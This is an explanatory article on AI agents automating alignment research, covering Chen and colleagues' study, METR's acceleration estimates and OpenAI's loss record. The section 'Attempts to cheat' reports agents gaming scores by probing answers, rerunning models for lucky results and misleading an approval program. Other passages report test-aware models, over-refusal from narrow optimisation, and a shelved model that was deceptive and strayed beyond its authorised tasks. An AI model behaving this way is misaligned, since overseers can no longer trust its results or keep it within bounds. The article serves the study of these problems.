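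Each fault had three to five tests. A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 40%, 40% and 5% of the gap on three tests, its combined score is 20%, whereas an ordinary average would be 28%. A method that brings no improvement on one of the tests scores zero overall, so the agents could not score well by concentrating on the easiest tests.

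Scores rose on all ten faults. The top method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. But the gains were partial. The best method for sycophancy, for example, closed 26% of the gap.

Having several tests was essential. When a team of agents had only one prompt-injection test to improve, its winning method closed 71% of the gap on that test, but it closed 2% on another and made the model 12% worse on a third. With a single jailbreak test, some methods raised the score by making the model refuse harmless requests too.

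Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents new situations and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10. The rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection and from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception. A method from the middle of the ranking did almost as well on prompt injection (2.5) and slightly better on deception (5.4). Much of the later searching may therefore have improved test scores without making the models behave better, although two faults are too few to be sure.

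As a side effect, the small models became worse at following exact instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. They still passed the study's check on general ability, but that check could reliably detect only losses of more than about 11 to 13 points.

The last experiment most closely resembles the plan in which each agent helps to align a slightly more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores two points higher than Sonnet 5 on an index of general ability. After training on this data, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 examples. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the tests did not check whether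 the improvement would last through further reinforcement learning.

### Experienced researchers against agents

Twenty-eight human researchers contributed 30 ideas to the comparison. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI to search for papers and write up their proposals, but the ideas had to be their own. Their proposals covered seven of the faults.

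The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three, no human idea both improved every test and preserved the model's general ability. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average, which is a fairer measure of how long they needed to beat a working idea.

Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour. If a team of five agents ran for the 6.4 hours, it cost about $130, excluding chips. One idea from a human researcher cost up to $1,200.

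The rules favoured the agents in at least two ways. First, the people could not revise their ideas, so a method that helped on four tests and slightly hurt the fifth scored zero, whereas an agent could see the weak result and repair the method. Second, the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. If 150 equally good methods differed only by chance, the top score would on average exceed the true value by about 2.6 times the typical random error, compared with about 1 times for the best of four, which is roughly the number of human ideas per fault. The held-out benchmarks show that the agents' progress was not merely luck, but not how people would have done with 150 attempts.

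The newsletter Import AI (2026) described choosing research directions as the only meaningful role left to people in the weak-to-strong study. In that study, agents progressed faster and reached a higher final score when each was given a different, loosely described direction. Chen and colleagues, however, found that 30 teams given a detailed human idea to start from did about as well as 30 that chose their own. Giving five agents different human ideas did not help either, because within about 20 attempts their work was no more varied than that of agents that had started from one idea.

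The two results are consistent if agents benefit from encouragement to spread out but not from a finished plan. Wen and colleagues had also found that detailed ideas prepared in advance by Claude led to much worse results than loose directions. But the later agents were more capable and had a survey of past research to draw on, so the studies can't be compared cleanly.

That survey contained a good deal of human guidance. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed one approach that people had published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%. Each condition had only one run, but the result suggests that published alignment research helps prepare agents even when they do not need a person to choose the next experiment.

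### Attempts to cheat

Agents in both studies looked for ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. In the weak-to-strong study, agents changed a single answer and resubmitted the whole set to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. They also trained the same model repeatedly with different random settings and kept the luckiest result. In the coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge, which made the weak teacher unnecessary. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

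The later study had stricter rules, hid its test examples and had a second program review the agents' work afterwards. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent retrained the same model, hoping for a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated the format of the tests, and eight involved misleading the program that approved proposals, with some attempts counted more than once. Only one of the 39, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported result.

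The 2.4% rate is reassuring only if the review found most of the cheating. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and an agent more intent on high scores could tamper with the scoring or select its evidence. Agents also broke rules during other evaluations in 2026, in one case seriously enough for METR to investigate.

### Mathematics, where a computer can check the result

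In an experiment, researchers choose the task and can compare how people and agents perform on it. Records of use cover real work on a much larger scale, but usually nobody has done the same work without AI, so outsiders have to infer how much the agents contributed. Mathematics has the clearest records because whether a finished proof is correct does not depend on who wrote it.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, Retraction Watch reported that month. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them. That rate yields hundreds of results for someone who can try 4,000 problems, but it would be a poor chance for a mathematician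 with one particular problem.

Xena's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 325 of the papers, or about 45%, came with proof code that a computer can check. The check will catch a sign error like the one that led to the withdrawals if it breaks the argument. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, but that is usually much quicker than checking the proof. The other 400 or so papers need expert readers, and at a week each they would take one mathematician about eight years.

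These results, like the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, are strong evidence that agents can do original and difficult research when a correct answer is easy to recognise, but weaker evidence about alignment. The model's failures on mathematical problems were usually harmless, and a checked proof of the right statement is what mathematicians wanted. A high score on a deception test, by contrast, is only a sign that a model may be honest elsewhere.

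### How much AI is speeding up AI development

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed public account so far of how much agents are speeding up an AI developer. METR investigated for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen staff and had access to Anthropic's internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

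The estimate relies mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Across all developers' models, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, agents alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast.

Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no bottleneck or steeply diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

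Anthropic's progress may have sped up simply because it caught up with an older advance. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, so it could have made the same improvement a year later. That would also explain why the speed-up looks smaller when METR includes other developers. If Anthropic was catching up, its progress should settle at the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024, but if agents are responsible, it should keep accelerating as they improve.

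Measures of individual productivity also suggest a speed-up, but they are less reliable. METR (2026) cites self-reported estimates of about four times from Anthropic and about two times from METR's own research, and both reports recommend great caution. Anthropic states that its contributors add eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. From this, Thomas Kwa infers in METR's *Notes* that coding agents make each researcher somewhat more than twice as productive. Counting code can mislead, though. In an earlier METR test, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests.

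One threshold in Anthropic's safety rules is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

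### Reading OpenAI's prediction record

OpenAI published a different kind of record in November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models, which measures how badly they predict unseen text before they receive any further training. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th piece of a text with n pieces, the loss is

−(1/n)·(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ).

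At METR, Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the record, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, a sevenfold acceleration. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability that its models gave to the correct next token rose by 2% a year before that date and 17% a year after it.

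The ratio is so high partly because the earlier progress was so slow. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were almost three years apart. Loss has recently been falling about three times as fast as its average over the whole four years, which was about 0.047 a year on METR's fit. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests an explanation that doesn't involve help from AI, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI accepts that its test set is small.

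Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. Conversely, OpenAI's loss shows a break that does not appear in two general capability indices. METR's explanation, which it regards only as a hypothesis, is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

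The records from Anthropic and OpenAI therefore both show that progress has accelerated, but each company's history could explain the acceleration with little contribution from AI. METR's judgement that AI caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic deserves considerable weight because METR's staff saw the private evidence. OpenAI's loss record provides little further evidence that AI was the cause.

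### Whether alignment research is speeding up as much

There seems to be no comparable measurement for alignment research. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks and pretraining loss measures prediction, so neither tracks what researchers have learned about whether models can be trusted. Anthropic argues for automating safety research partly because the research needs to keep pace, but the company's experiments measure what agents can do on selected problems, not how fast the whole field is moving.

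How much agents speed up alignment research as a whole depends on how much of the work has a clear score. Suppose agents make the scored work ten times as fast and leave the rest unchanged. By a rough calculation, the whole field then goes twice as fast only if scored work originally made up at least 56% of the total. If it made up 30%, the field speeds up by a factor of about 1.4. Nobody has measured this share, but Wen and colleagues observe that most of today's alignment research does not have an outcome that a computer can score.

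Evidence about the remaining work is mostly discouraging. People would have to design more and better tests to keep the agents busy, because METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations they reviewed useful. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is closer to the conceptual side of alignment. These results describe the models of November 2026. Either weakness could disappear quickly, although reinforcement learning is poorly suited to removing it.

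Alignment tests may also become less informative as models improve. METR's *Notes* describe a study by Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor in which agents examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models are getting better at telling the two apart, often because a situation looks fake or a task looks like a trap. Researchers therefore have to use some of the time that agents save them to make their tests more realistic.

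Feedback may slow down too. Chen and colleagues' agents needed only half an hour to train a small model, so each could make about 30 attempts in a two-day search. Some of the more serious faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days. If one test took two days, the same search would allow only one attempt. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

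Agents are probably making work on known, measurable faults much faster. For alignment research as a whole, the evidence doesn't support a speed-up as large as the one METR found in capabilities, but doesn't rule it out either. If capabilities now advance twice as fast and alignment research only 1.4 times as fast, alignment researchers will have done about 30% less work by the time AI reaches any given level of capability than they would have without these speed-ups.

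One response is a proposal by Pachocki that developers agree on capability limits, based on loss and other measures, and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve in reply, but objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. The proposal also needs a trustworthy measure of progress in understanding AI, which is harder to define than loss.

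### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because of the model's alignment. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

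The tests found a problem before release, and OpenAI acted on the result even though this delayed a major product. A failed test is more informative than a passed one, since a model that recognises a test has more reason to hide a fault than to invent one. But the decision also shows that deception was still a serious problem in one of the most advanced models about a month after Anthropic's agents had reduced it in a two-billion-parameter model.

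OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from better alignment methods, or whether AI agents helped find them. The company writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.
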